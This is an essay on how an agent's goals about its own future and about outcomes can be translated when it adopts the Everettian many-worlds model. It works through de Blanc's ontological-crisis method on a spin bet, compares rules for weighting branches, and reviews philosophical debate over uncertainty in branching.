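# Everettian branching and self-referring goals: what happens to "my future" and "the outcome" when the agent splits

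## Background: ontological crises, branching worlds and goals that mention the agent

An agent faces an ontological crisis when it has stated its goals in terms of one account of the world and then comes to believe another, in which those terms have no clear meaning. The many-worlds account of quantum mechanics, which the physicist Hugh Everett published in 1957, causes such a crisis for ordinary goals. On Everett's account, every possible result of a chance event occurs, each in its own part of reality, and a person who watches the event has a later self in each part. Someone who wants to be rich next year, or wants a gamble to succeed, assumes there will be one future self and one result, but on Everett's account there is more than one of each.

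### Goals and world models

The term "ontological crisis" comes from de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). The paper considers agents that plan with a model of their surroundings and whose goals are given by a utility function, which assigns each possible state of the world a number, higher for better. The function is defined only for the states in the agent's original model. If the agent replaces that model with a more accurate one, it has no numbers for the new states and cannot compare plans until it gets them.

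De Blanc's motivating example was the move from classical to quantum physics. An agent that uses a classical model of physics must keep a region of space at a fixed temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the agent's utility does too. But in a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects, and the model may not refer to them at all. De Blanc proposed mapping the new model's states onto the old model's states and using the utilities already assigned to those.

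His example concerns what things are made of, which is arguably the easier half of the problem. Physicists can recover temperature from a quantum description well enough. But on the many-worlds account, the same region may be warm in one part of reality and cold in another, and a definition of temperature, however good, does not determine which of the two the agent's goal was about.

Wei Dai applied the idea to people in a 2012 essay, *Ontological Crisis in Humans*. Dai imagined a robot that collects spare change around a house, with a world model of coins, furniture and pets. A prankster upgrades the model to particle physics, the utility function receives inputs of the wrong type, and the robot crashes. Dai suggested that human selfishness has a similar weakness. Our everyday model labels one object "SELF", and being selfish just means treating that object differently from the rest. A model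 made of particles has no such label. People get by because they keep the everyday model and add pieces of physics where they need them. Dai doubted that this habit would work in a future where people have many copies of themselves, which is already the case if Everett was right.

A self-referring goal is one whose statement mentions the agent or the agent's own situation, such as "that I am rich" or "that my experiment succeeds".

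### One measurement, two branches

Take an electron and measure its spin along a vertical axis. Spin is a property loosely like rotation, and this measurement only ever gives one of two results, "up" or "down". Before the measurement the electron can be in a superposition, a sum of the up state and the down state in which each has a number, its amplitude, in front of it:

√(2/3) |up⟩ + √(1/3) |down⟩

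Both parts of a superposition contribute to what happens, as interference shows. When physicists fire atoms at a barrier with two slits, the probability that an atom lands at a given point on the far screen is |ψ₁ + ψ₂|², where ψ₁ and ψ₂ are the amplitudes for the two routes. Adding the probabilities for the separate routes would give |ψ₁|² + |ψ₂|², which differs by a cross term. Interference therefore rules out the idea that the electron is really up or really down and we just don't know which.

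Now add an observer. Wallace (2026), in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, works through this step with Schrödinger's cat, and it goes the same way for a spin. A human being is one more physical system, with (very schematically) three relevant states: ready, sees up, sees down. If the electron is definitely up, or definitely down, a competent observation runs like this:

|up⟩ |ready⟩ → |up⟩ |sees up⟩

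|down⟩ |ready⟩ → |down⟩ |sees down⟩

The Schrödinger equation, which governs how quantum states change, is linear: a sum of states evolves into the sum of whatever each would have evolved into alone. These two lines therefore already fix what happens to the superposed electron:

(√(2/3) |up⟩ + √(1/3) |down⟩) |ready⟩ → √(2/3) |up⟩ |sees up⟩ + √(1/3) |down⟩ |sees down⟩

Each term in the superposition describes an ordinary observer who has seen a definite result rather than a blur. The observer and the electron are now entangled, meaning neither has a definite state except in relation to the other. If the observer tells a friend, the friend too ends up in both terms, having heard "up" in one and "down" in the other.

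Decoherence separates the two terms for good. Air molecules, light and even the weak gravity of the apparatus carry traces of the result into the surroundings, and the cross terms between the two parts very quickly become too small to matter. Blackshaw and Franklin (2026) stress in *Everettian Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* that decoherence involves no physics beyond the Schrödinger equation. After decoherence, each part develops as though the other were absent. A part of the quantum state that behaves this way is a branch, and the observer in each branch is a successor of the one who set up the measurement. Wallace calls a branch a world in the sense that Earth and Mars are worlds, meaning a piece of reality that interacts strongly with itself and hardly at all with the others.

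The weight of a branch is the squared size of its amplitude, here 2/3 for up and 1/3 for down. The weights of all branches sum to one. Quantum mechanics gets its statistical predictions from the Born rule, which equates the probability of a measurement result with its weight. Experiments have borne the rule out for a century, in some cases to thirteen decimal places. The rule is easy to interpret in textbooks that speak of the "collapse" of the quantum state, because there one of the two terms disappears on measurement, and a term's weight is its chance of being the one that stays. Everett dropped the collapse, so both terms stay, and it is no longer obvious what the weight is a chance of. A successor certainly cannot feel it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002), which the physicist Lev Vaidman revised in June 2026, calls weight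 the "measure of existence", and Vaidman remarks there that the world looks just as bright to him however tiny his own measure may be.

"Two branches" is a simplification. Decoherence does not produce sharp boundaries between branches, and Wallace points out that one description may have 100 branches and a finer one 10,000, with no fact about which number is right. "The up branch" is short for all the branches in which the result was up, and their total weight is 2/3 however finely we divide them.

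In this model, branching also happens outside the laboratory. A cosmic ray both strikes and misses a strand of DNA, and soon there is one branch with a mutated cell and one without. An agent that accepts the model must therefore expect to split all the time.

### How the model stands in 2026

Wallace argues that the many-worlds account is what one gets by taking the current practice of physics at face value, and he denies that it is just one of several interpretations to choose from. Physicists today apply the Schrödinger equation without collapse to systems of any size, including measuring devices. Rival theories add hidden particle positions or alter the equation so that collapse becomes a real process. They match the predictions of many worlds for slow particles in the absence of radiation, but none has satisfactorily reproduced those of quantum field theory, on which most of modern physics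 rests. Wallace allows that somebody might find another reading of the same formalism, with some philosophical drawbacks, and that experiments in the next few decades could vindicate a collapse theory.

Adlam and Barandes (2026), in *Against Many Worlds*, conclude instead that no version of the account is viable, because none can make sense of the Born rule. Other critics doubt that patterns in a quantum state could amount to tables and people. Blackshaw and Franklin, who survey the field without taking sides, find that the physics is relatively settled but that even supporters dispute the metaphysics.

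Working physicists are no more united. Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reports the results of a 2025 survey by the journal *Nature*, which received more than 1,100 replies from researchers. Many worlds was the favourite of 15 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for the Copenhagen interpretation, the practical approach that students usually learn, and 17 per cent for views on which the theory describes only our information. Only 24 per cent of respondents thought their favourite was correct.

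An agent cannot wait for the argument over many worlds to end. De Blanc expected a realistic agent to spread its belief over several models. If it gives many worlds even a 15 per cent chance, it has to know how good or bad that model's states are before it can work out the value of any action.

### Three kinds of goal

*Does Probability Require a Single History?* (Baxter, 2026) separates three claims, which helps to show which goals the new model disturbs. The claims are that a record of the result "up" exists, that the record in front of me reads "up", and that my future record will read "up". If an event has exactly one result, as believers in collapse hold, these are all true or all false, and "the result is up" can stand for any of them. On the many-worlds account, the claims are no longer equivalent. A record of "up" certainly exists, and so does a record of "down", but each successor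 has just one record in front of it. Before the measurement, "my future record" does not pick out one thing, because two later observers will continue me, each with the same continuity of body and memory that a single successor would have had under collapse.

A goal about my own future, such as "that I am rich", presupposes that exactly one later person will be me. In the many-worlds model, there is no such unique person. Lev Vaidman says that he corresponds to a single Lev in 2020 and to a multitude of Levs in 2030, and he thinks it meaningless to ask which of them he will be. Some Everettians think the question can be given a sense. Goals about my past don't raise this problem, since every branch has only one history. In a way, neither do the successors' goals, since each successor can say "I am rich" and be plainly right or wrong. The problem arises for the agent before the split, who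 has to act.

A goal about the outcome, such as "that the treatment works", need not mention the agent, but it presupposes that the event has one result. Suppose a cure depends on whether radiation happens to hit the DNA of the last few cancer cells. Then the patient recovers in some branches and dies in others, and according to *A Heptalemma for Quantum Mechanics* (2025), there is no fact about which outcome actually results. The doctor can be sure that the treatment works in some branches and fails in others, but neither fact has much to do with what the doctor wanted.

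A quantum split leaves the agent without a single future self and without a single outcome, but these two problems can occur separately. If a machine duplicated people in a world without branching, the goal "that I am rich" would become ambiguous, but "that the treatment works" would not. In a branching world, a doctor who is sure to die before the treatment begins has no successors, but her hope for the patient still has no single outcome to refer to. The goal "that my experiment succeeds" has both problems because it refers to both the agent and an outcome.

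Some goals do not depend on any split, such as that the proof I published is valid or that I kept the promise I made last year. These carry over unchanged because the new model removes nothing they presuppose. Fewer goals are like this than it seems. The goal that the bridge is still standing tomorrow is not one of them, because Adlam and Barandes insist that almost any pattern of events one can think of occurs in some branch, and that includes the bridge falling for no reason. Such branches have minute weight, but an agent that ignores them for that reason has already decided that a branch matters less when its weight is small, which was not part of its old goal.

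### The spin bet

Return to the electron with weight 2/3 for up and 1/3 for down, and let an agent choose between two contracts before anyone measures it. The payoffs are in units of utility:

| Contract | Result up (weight 2/3) | Result down (weight 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Bet | 6 | 0 |
| Safe | 3.8 | 3.8 |

An agent with a single-outcome model, in which the measurement has exactly one result, follows the Born rule and treats the weights as probabilities. Bet then has an expected utility of 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 0 = 4, and Safe has 3.8. The utilities already account for any dislike of risk, so the agent chooses Bet.

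Now the agent comes to believe the many-worlds model. The electron, the weights and the contracts haven't changed, but the figure of 4 was an average over two possibilities, only one of which would come true. In the new model, signing Bet leads to one successor with 6 and another with 0, and signing Safe leads to two successors with 3.8 each. The agent knows everything that will happen in either case. But its utility function has values for "I receive 6" and "I receive 0", and none for a world where one successor receives 6 and the other receives 0.

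Once the agent believes that both results occur, it needs a way to weight its two successors. It could weight them 2/3 and 1/3, which again makes Bet worth 4 and the better choice. It could also count them equally, since each is as real as the other, in which case Bet is worth only 3 and Safe is better. The old goal gives no reason to prefer either method, because the question of how to weight successors could not come up in the old model.

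## Translating a utility function when one outcome becomes many

De Blanc's procedure for translating a utility function to a new model might fill the gap we saw in the spin bet. It uses only the structure of the old and new models, so if it worked for branching, the agent could weight its successors without making any further choice about what it values.

### De Blanc's method

De Blanc worked with finite state models, which have a finite number of states that the agent does not observe directly. At each step the agent takes an action, the model moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent gets a sensor reading with a probability that depends only on the new state. A transition matrix Tˣ for each action x and a single sensor matrix A describe the whole model. Each column of Tˣ lists the probabilities of the next state from one current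 state, and each column of A lists the probabilities of the readings in one state.

If U is the utility function on the old model's states and φ maps the new model's states to the old ones, the translated utility function is U∘φ, meaning "apply φ, then U". The map φ can also send a new state to a mixture of old states. The new state's utility is then the average of theirs, weighted by their proportions in the mixture.

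De Blanc wanted the choice of φ to depend on the structure of the models, not on how their states are labeled. If the two models are isomorphic, meaning identical apart from labels, φ should pair each state with its counterpart, and if they are nearly isomorphic, it should nearly do so. He therefore introduced a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones (not always a true inverse), and compared how well each model reproduces the other's behavior. Translating a state of the new model into the old model with φ, applying an action there, and translating the result back with φ⁻¹ should give nearly the same result as applying the action directly in the new model. The same should hold when starting from the old model, and the two models should agree, after translation, on the sensor readings.

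De Blanc measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution P and an approximation Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Qᵢ)

This is zero when the two are equal, and it grows without limit as Q's probability for something that really can happen shrinks to nothing. For two matrices, one adds up the divergences of their columns. The agent then looks for the pair φ and φ⁻¹ that minimises

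Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The sensor terms here follow the wording of de Blanc's paper, in which A₀φ is close to A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ is close to A₀. His printed formula has an extra map in front of each, which must be a mistake, since the matrix sizes in his own example make that multiplication impossible.

In that example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points and kept the best map from the new squares to the old ones. This map sends each end to the corresponding end, and the middle square to an almost even mixture (0.503 and 0.496) of the two old inner squares. The translated utility is 1 at the right-hand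 end and 0 everywhere else, so the agent walks to that end, as one would hope. If the old utilities had been 0, 1, 2 and 3 along the corridor, the new ones would be 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3. That also looks right, because the extra square lies between two squares the agent already knew.

In an early forum discussion of Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, one commenter thought that changing ontologies raised so many hard philosophical problems that the search for an algorithm was "doomed or at least highly premature". Another saw no reason to use the Kullback–Leibler divergence in particular, which gives different answers depending on which distribution one treats as the true one. De Blanc himself called the method ad hoc and too slow for large models. The details of the formula do little harm in the corridor example, but with branches they can determine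 which contract the agent signs.

### The spin bet under de Blanc's method

De Blanc did not apply his method to branching, and the calculation below is an original illustration. Suppose the agent has already signed Bet and can only wait. Its old, single-outcome model has three states: Ready, Up and Down. Ready leads to Up with probability 2/3 and to Down with probability 1/3. The result then stays on record, so Up leads only to Up and Down only to Down. The sensor shows "ready", "up" or "down" to match the state. Up has utility 6 and Down has utility 0. The model for Safe is the same, except that Up and Down both have utility 3.8.

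To use the method, the agent must decide what counts as a state of the many-worlds model. Suppose first that a state is one branch. The new model then also has three states, and if the agent enters the weights 2/3 and 1/3 as transition probabilities, its tables are identical to the old ones. Pairing each new state with the old state of the same name gives a total divergence of zero, so Bet is still worth 4.

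But the agent has assumed the answer. In the many-worlds model, Ready leads to both Up and Down, and the agent has written the weights in the cells where probabilities belong. An agent that favoured branch counting would have written 1/2 and 1/2. The sensor readings would still make φ pair the up states with each other and the down states with each other, and Bet would come out at 3. The method leaves the disputed numbers unchanged.

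Now suppose that a state is the whole universe, which is closer to what Everettians believe. There are two states, Ready and Split. Ready always leads to Split, and Split leads to itself. The sensor matrix still needs probabilities for "up" and "down" in Split, so suppose the agent uses the weights. This already treats them as probabilities, though only of what the agent sees. The best φ sends Ready to Ready, and the best φ⁻¹ sends Up and Down both to Split. φ sends Split to a mixture of Up with share q and Down with share 1 − q, where q is still undetermined.

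Every term that depends on q is a multiple of −log q or of −log(1 − q):

| Comparison | Multiple of −log q | Multiple of −log(1 − q) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings in Split | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| What follows Ready | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| What follows Up | 1 | 0 |
| What follows Down | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 7/3 | 5/3 |

A sum of the form −a log q − b log(1 − q) is smallest at q = a/(a + b), which here is 7/12. The map therefore sends Split to the mixture (7/12, 5/12) instead of (2/3, 1/3). The translated utility of Split is 7/12 × 6 = 3.5 under Bet and 3.8 under Safe, so the agent switches to preferring Safe even though it entered the Born rule's numbers.

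The rows for Up and Down pull q towards 1/2. In the old model, a record of "up" stays "up". But if we translate Up into the new model, it becomes Split, and if we then let a step pass and translate back, we get Up with only share q. The formula adds a penalty of −log q for this mismatch and −log(1 − q) for the matching one with Down. The two penalties count equally because the formula adds up the columns of a matrix without weighting them by how likely the agent is to be in each state. These two rows alone would give q = 1/2, the other two alone would give 2/3, and all four together give 7/12.

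The compromise also moves for reasons that should be irrelevant. Give the agent m actions that all do the same thing, such as m buttons connected to nothing. The three transition rows then count m times while the sensor row counts once, and the share of "up" becomes

q = (2 + 5m)/(3 + 9m)

With two useless buttons the minimum is at 4/7, and as the number of buttons grows it approaches 5/9, where Bet is worth about 3.33. But if the apparatus wipes its record after each reading, so that Up, Down and Split all lead back to Ready, the rows for Up and Down contribute nothing, the minimum is at 2/3, and Bet wins again. Nobody would think that a successor's importance depends on the number of useless buttons or on whether the record is wiped.

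The problem is partly due to the two-state model. In a finite state model, each reading depends only on the current state, so an agent in Split could see "up" at one step and "down" at the next. But each successor sees one result and keeps seeing it. To represent this, the state would have to include which result the successor saw. The states would then be branches again, and the weights would again stand in for probabilities.

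Whichever model one uses, the last step of the method also assumes that when φ sends a state to a mixture, the state's value is the average of the utilities in that mixture. An average is reasonable for the extra square in the corridor. But an agent that cares most about its worst-off successor could not learn this from de Blanc's procedure, because Bet would be worth 0 only if φ ignored the up branch altogether.

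### Whether the method fits quantum mechanics at all

One could object that de Blanc's method does not apply to a quantum universe at all. His models belong to the family of Markov decision processes, the standard way of describing an agent that acts step by step in a world that changes partly by chance. In such a process the world is always in exactly one state, even if the agent doesn't know which, and a quantum universe is not a process of that kind.

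*Quantum POMDPs* (Barry, Barry and Aaronson, 2014) defines a quantum version of the decision process in which the agent acts on a quantum state and receives measurement results. The agent keeps track of the quantum state much as an ordinary robot keeps track of its beliefs about where it is. But the robot has a real location behind its beliefs, while a superposition has no hidden real state behind it. This difference affects what can be computed. In the ordinary case, an algorithm can always determine whether some plan is certain to reach a given goal state in a finite number of steps, but the paper proves that no algorithm can do this in general in the quantum case.

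The objection is too sweeping, however. *Quantum Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that these quantum processes are equivalent to classical ones in which the quantum state serves as the classical state and the random element is treated as noise. Classical processes with finitely many states can approximate them, and plans that are optimal for the approximation can come arbitrarily close to the best possible performance. So one could, in principle, apply de Blanc's method to such an approximation.

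It would not help with branching, though, because Barry and colleagues define a single-outcome model of a quantum system, in which a measurement takes the system to one of several next states, each with its Born-rule probability. Anyone who translates goals into this model has already turned the weights into transition probabilities, as in the three-state version of the spin bet.

### Utility as an operator

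Another approach gives up matching states and expresses the agent's utility directly in quantum terms, as a self-adjoint operator. An operator is a linear rule that turns one state vector into another. Physicists represent measurable quantities such as energy by self-adjoint operators, whose eigenvalues are always real numbers. The agent would then act to maximize the expectation of its utility operator.

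To see what this amounts to, let the operator A multiply the state of branch i by the number uᵢ, the utility of that branch on its own:

A|i⟩ = uᵢ|i⟩

The universe after a measurement is in the state |ψ⟩ = Σαᵢ|i⟩, so A|ψ⟩ = Σαᵢuᵢ|i⟩. The branches are orthogonal, which means that the product ⟨j|i⟩ is zero for two different branches and one for a branch with itself. When we multiply out ⟨ψ|A|ψ⟩, all the cross terms vanish and we get

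⟨ψ|A|ψ⟩ = Σ|αᵢ|²uᵢ = Σwᵢuᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of branch i. De Vos, de Cooman and colleagues (2025), in *A decision-theoretic approach to dealing with uncertainty in quantum mechanics*, prove the same identity as a lemma. For Bet, the operator has the value 6 on the up branch and 0 on the down branch, and its expectation is 4. For Safe it has the value 3.8 on both, and its expectation is 3.8. The agent signs Bet.

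This proposal has two advantages. The agent needs no list of probabilities for what it will observe, and its utility is defined for every quantum state, including those in which decoherence has not yet produced separate branches. But an agent that began with a single-outcome model still needs a way to get the operator.

Most of the literature on quantum decisions takes the payoffs as given, and none of the three works described here derives a utility function from an older goal. In *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions*, Deutsch (1999) considers a game that pays the measured value of a quantity X in units of utility. He argues that a rational player who knows the state must value the game at ⟨ψ|X|ψ⟩. De Vos and colleagues also take the utility scale as given. They require the reward to equal the eigenvalue whenever the result is certain, add three further postulates, and derive the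 same formula for all other states. *Dynamic consistency of expected utility under non-classical (quantum) uncertainty* (Danilov, Lambert-Mogiliansky and Vergopoulos, 2017) starts with a utility function u on prizes and a separate belief functional β, which assigns a number to each possible measurement result. The value of a quantum lottery is Σu(xᵢ)β(Pᵢ), where Pᵢ is the operator for the result that pays xᵢ.

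For the spin bet, the agent has the utilities of the single results, 6 and 0, but these don't determine the operator. Self-adjoint operators on an n-dimensional space form a space of n² dimensions, so even if we treat each branch as a single dimension, an operator for two branches has four adjustable real numbers. The old utility function gives two of them. The other two determine how much value depends on the relative phase of the branches, which has no counterpart in a single-outcome model. Setting them to zero is the obvious choice and probably the right one, but it is an assumption the agent has to add to the old utility function.

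The larger assumption is that the agent should maximise an expectation at all. Let the weight of the up branch be w instead of 2/3. The expectation for Bet is then 6w, which rises smoothly from 0 to 6. Someone who counts the two branches equally values Bet at 3 whenever w is between 0 and 1, but at 6 when w is 1 and there is no down branch. No operator's expectation jumps like that, so an agent that adopts a utility operator has already decided that branches matter in proportion to their weight. Deutsch, and later Wallace, set out to prove that rationality requires this.

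### Four ways to combine branches

*One world versus many* (2009), a critique of the many-worlds account, contains a useful list of the alternatives. Its setting is an imaginary multiverse with a machine that has a red button. When someone presses the button, their universe disappears and several new ones replace it, identical except for the number the machine has printed on a tape. The inhabitants know this and like to bet on the numbers. They see a bet as a way of dividing goods among their successors, and they can disagree about which divisions are best.

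Four of these views give the following results for the spin bet, if we treat up and down as one branch each:

| Rule for combining branches | Value of Bet | Value of Safe | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average by weight | 4 | 3.8 | Bet |
| Average by branch counting | 3 | 3.8 | Safe |
| Worst branch | 0 | 3.8 | Safe |
| Best branch | 6 | 3.8 | Bet |

An agent could also care about its median successor, the one in the middle when all of them are ranked by how well they do. It would value Bet at 6, since more than half the weight is in the up branch. Two rules that agree on this bet will disagree on some other bet. If the up branch had a weight of only 1/10, an agent using the weighted average would value Bet at 0.6 and sign Safe, but an agent that cared only about its best-off successor would still sign Bet.

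The rule of considering only the best branch would seem like wishful thinking in a single-outcome model, because the best result may well never happen. In a branching world it does happen, and the successor who gets it is as real as the rest. *One world versus many* mainly argues that each of these rules is well defined and has an intelligible motive, and that calling all but one of them irrational is dogma. Hilary Greaves and Wayne Myrvold had proposed axioms for decisions in branching worlds that only averaging by weight satisfies. The worst-branch and best-branch rules violate their continuity axiom, which requires roughly that changing the payoffs in a small enough part of the branches should not reverse a preference. The paper objects that such axioms only restate a preference for averaging in more abstract terms.

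I would not put all four on a level, however coherent they are.

Almost anything happens in some branch, so the worst branch after signing Bet is about as bad as the worst branch after signing Safe, and the best branches are about equally good. Outside a toy example, the worst-branch rule would therefore nearly always end in a tie. The version in *One world versus many* breaks ties by the total weight of the worst branches, so in practice an agent that follows it ends up comparing weights. Branch counting has a different problem, since there is no fact about how many branches there are.

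These are objections to the rules as guides to action. They don't come from the translation of the old goal, and a better translation method than de Blanc's would probably not supply them either. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when translation between models is certain to succeed. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about what they can observe but may explain the observations with different hidden variables. Alice wants a guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variables Bob uses, so long as his also account for all the connections between the observations. She has it exactly when her own variable meets two conditions:

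- Mediation: once we know the variable, the separate observations carry no further information about one another.
- Redundancy: each observation is enough by itself to work out the variable.

Bob's variable must account for all the information one observation gives about another, so if each observation alone determines Alice's variable, Bob's must determine it too. Conversely, Bob can use either observation as his variable, so Alice can be sure that his variable determines hers only if each observation does. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium meets both conditions, because every large enough portion of the gas has the same temperature and the portions are otherwise independent. This suggests that de Blanc's agent could translate the temperature of its heated region of space.

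The result of a spin measurement also seems to meet these conditions, at least approximately. The display, the observer's notes and the friend's memory are each enough to show that the result was "up", and they have little in common beyond that result. An agent that changes to the many-worlds model can therefore still pick out the branches in which the result was up. But Wentworth and Lorell assume that both models assign the same probabilities to the observations, and their theorem is about translating variables, not about valuing a universe in which a variable takes two values at once.

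Two more imaginary multiverses in *One world versus many* show why observations cannot fill this gap. In one, pressing the button creates three identical universes with a 0 on the tape and one with a 1. In the other, it creates one of each, and no weights exist. Only an inhabitant of the first has a fair reason to give the 0 result three times the importance of the 1 result. But each inhabitant sees a single tape, and every possible sequence of 0s and 1s occurs in both multiverses, so they cannot tell from the tape which kind of multiverse they live in.

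The same holds for the spin bet. Under all four rules, the successor in the up branch sees "up" and receives 6, and the successor in the down branch sees "down" and receives 0. An agent that only requires its new model to match the old one's predictions within each branch can therefore accept any of the four. The utility of each single result carries over unchanged, but the agent needs some other basis for choosing the rule that combines them.

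## The uncertainty reading: one future, not known which

On the uncertainty reading of branching, an agent facing the spin bet really can be unsure which result it will see. "My future" then means the future it will have, and "the outcome" means the result it will find. The weights 2/3 and 1/3 can serve as probabilities again, and the old utilities of 6, 0 and 3.8 need no new rule to combine them. Wallace wrote in *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited* (2002) that an agent that regards its own splitting as uncertain can use ordinary decision theory "without modification".

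But an agent that knows the quantum state and the Schrödinger equation also knows that one successor will see up and another will see down, so defenders of the reading have to find something the agent doesn't know.

### Saunders's argument by elimination

Simon Saunders, a philosopher of physics, argued for this reading in *Time, Quantum Mechanics, and Probability* (1998). He and his main critics assume that a person's survival consists only in physical and mental continuity, and that a complete physical description settles all facts about minds. Together, these assumptions rule out an easy explanation of the uncertainty, in which a soul enters one branch and leaves a mere copy in the other.

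Take an observer, Alice, who is about to measure the electron. Saunders saw three things she might expect:

1. nothing at all, as if she were about to die
2. to become both of her successors
3. to become exactly one of them, without knowing which

He dismissed the first option because the Alice of this moment will not exist a moment later even if nobody splits, and we don't treat that as death. Having two people continue her life can hardly be worse for her than having one. Against the second, he pointed out that the successors do not speak in unison or share a mind, and that they witness different events. He added that we have no idea what expecting to see two conflicting results at once would amount to. Only the third option remains. The argument doesn't depend on quantum mechanics, and it would apply equally if a surgeon divided Alice's brain and put the halves into two bodies.

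An argument by elimination must list every possibility, but the second item on this list is ambiguous. Alice might expect a single experience in which the display reads both up and down, or two experiences, one of up and one of down, in two separate lives. Saunders's objection rules out only the single blended experience.

Greaves (2003) defends that other possibility in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*. She describes the case in terms of person-stages, where a stage is a person at one moment. There is one stage before the measurement and two after it, and both later stages continue the earlier one in the way that normally makes someone the same person. Greaves then proposes that "Alice will see up" means that some later stage continues Alice and sees up. By this definition, Alice will see up and will also see down. She knows this, and she should expect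 whatever she knows she will see. So she should expect to see each result, though not both together, and she has nothing left to be unsure about.

Greaves reports a rejoinder that Saunders made in conversation. Perhaps Alice can be certain only of what all her successors will see. Each of them will see one definite result, so she can be certain of that, but she can't be certain of seeing up, because some of them won't. On this view there is no fact about which result she will see, and she can be unsure which she will see even though she knows every fact.

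Greaves answers that a person can be unsure whether something is so only if there is a fact they don't know. She compares the question "where exactly is the electron?", asked when the electron is in a superposition of places. A physicist who knows the quantum state drops the question rather than being unsure of the answer, because the question assumes that the electron has an exact position. "Which result will I see?" likewise assumes a unique successor. Under a collapse theory, by contrast, only one result occurs. If there are facts about the future, that result is one of them, and Alice doesn't know it.

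Defining uncertainty between two results as giving some importance to both when deciding would make Alice uncertain, but that uncertainty could not justify using decision theory, which was the reason for wanting it. Jeremy Butterfield sides with Saunders in *On Time chez Dummett* (2014) because no successor observes both results. Greaves agrees that none does, so this cannot settle the dispute between Saunders and Greaves. To settle it, Saunders's side needed a fact that Alice doesn't know.

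### Two people in one body

In *Branching and Uncertainty* (2008), Saunders and Wallace looked for that fact in David Lewis's theory of personal identity. Lewis was addressing a puzzle that arises whenever a person splits. If Alice is both the person who later sees up and the person who later sees down, those two people should be identical, but they plainly are not. His solution was to count a person as a whole life, made up of stages from birth to death. Two lives can share their early stages, as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac before they fork. On this view, two people already share Alice's body before the measurement.

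Saunders and Wallace add that "I" refers to the whole life of whoever is speaking. Alice can then know everything about the quantum state and still not know which of the two people she is. In the spin bet, one of them will receive 6 and the other 0. "I will be rich" is true of one and false of the other, so the goal is again about one particular future, which seems to meet Greaves's condition.

They apply the same idea to worlds, writing that we don't know "which branch, big-bang to end-of-time" is ours. Goals about an outcome depend on this extension. The doctor who is sure to die before the treatment begins has no successors, so she can't wonder which of them she will be, but she can still wonder whether she belongs to a world in which her patient recovers.

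Peter Lewis and Paul Tappenden objected to this use of "I". They argued that before the split, both people share one body and one voice, so when Alice points at herself, she points at both. Her words "I don't know which one I am" therefore cannot pick out one of the two to express that person's ignorance. Jenann Ismael had written that there could be real uncertainty about the future in an Everett universe. In her *Addendum to How to Combine Chance and Determinism*, she recalls finding one part of Peter Lewis's paper so convincing that she could not believe she had ever thought otherwise, until she looked up her own abstract.

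Saunders and Wallace reply that one utterance can carry two meanings if two people make it. When two people who share a mouth say "I will see up", one is right and the other wrong. Nothing seems to forbid this way of assigning meanings. Lu (2022), in *Personal Identity and Uncertainty in the Everett Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, is willing to grant it but raises the harder question of whether the speakers have anything to be uncertain about. Before the split there is one stage, with one brain and one thought. In David Lewis's theory, "two people are present" only means that there are two ways of joining this stage to later ones. If we join it to the stages that see up, the thought belongs to the up person, and if we join it to the others, it belongs to the down person. We choose how to group the stages, and no hidden fact makes one grouping correct.

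Lu considers a possible solution, in which two thoughts, exactly alike, occur in the one brain before the split. Each thinker can then wonder which of the two it is, and there is a true answer, although nobody could discover it. Saunders and Wallace come close to this view when they call it "somewhat natural" to attribute two sets of thoughts to the two people. But both sides began by assuming that a complete physical description settles the facts about minds, and it doesn't if one physical state supports two minds that nothing physical distinguishes. The proposal also brings back something very like a soul, and a soul would have solved Saunders's problem without any argument.

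Lewis, who proposed the theory, held a view that gives Saunders and Wallace little support. He thought that if two futures are equally mine, "it is nonsense to wonder which way it will be", because it will be both ways. Since he did wonder about the future, he preferred to think that worlds never share parts.

### Overlapping and diverging worlds

Wilson (2012), in *Everettian quantum mechanics without branching time*, applies Lewis's preference for divergence over overlap to quantum mechanics. Two worlds overlap if they share an early segment, so that the same Alice and the same electron belong to both. They diverge if they are exactly alike up to some time but share no parts. In that case there are two Alices from the start, each with her own electron, and neither ever splits.

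The mathematics permits both pictures. Physicists can describe a world as a history, a list of the properties of things at successive times. Suppose two histories agree until the last entry, which reads "up" in one and "down" in the other. An entry that appears in both lists might stand for a single event in both worlds, or for a kind of event that happens once in each, as the same word can be printed twice on a page. Wilson finds nothing in the practice of physicists that distinguishes these two readings.

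The choice affects what "the outcome will be up" means when Alice utters it before the measurement:

| Picture | Status of the sentence | What Alice can be unsure of |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | True relative to one history and false relative to the other, with no truth value of its own | Nothing |
| Overlap, with Saunders and Wallace's account of meaning | True for one of the speakers who share her body and false for the other | Which speaker she is |
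| Divergence | True or false outright, depending on the world she is in | Which world she is in |

Wilson's case against plain overlap is about goals. Someone who hates war hopes that there will be no sea battle tomorrow. If that person belongs to both a history with a battle and a history without one, nothing remains to be hoped for. Wilson discusses a proposal by Nuel Belnap and colleagues that asserting something about the future means committing oneself to being vindicated in some histories and impugned in others. Hope might then be a commitment to being relieved in some and disappointed in others. Wilson objects that hoping your team wins tomorrow would then be a different kind of attitude from hoping that it won yesterday, when you haven't heard the score. The proposal would also be of little use to an agent making a decision. The agent already knows that if it signs Bet, one successor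 will be relieved and the other disappointed, and it wants to know whether that is a good result.

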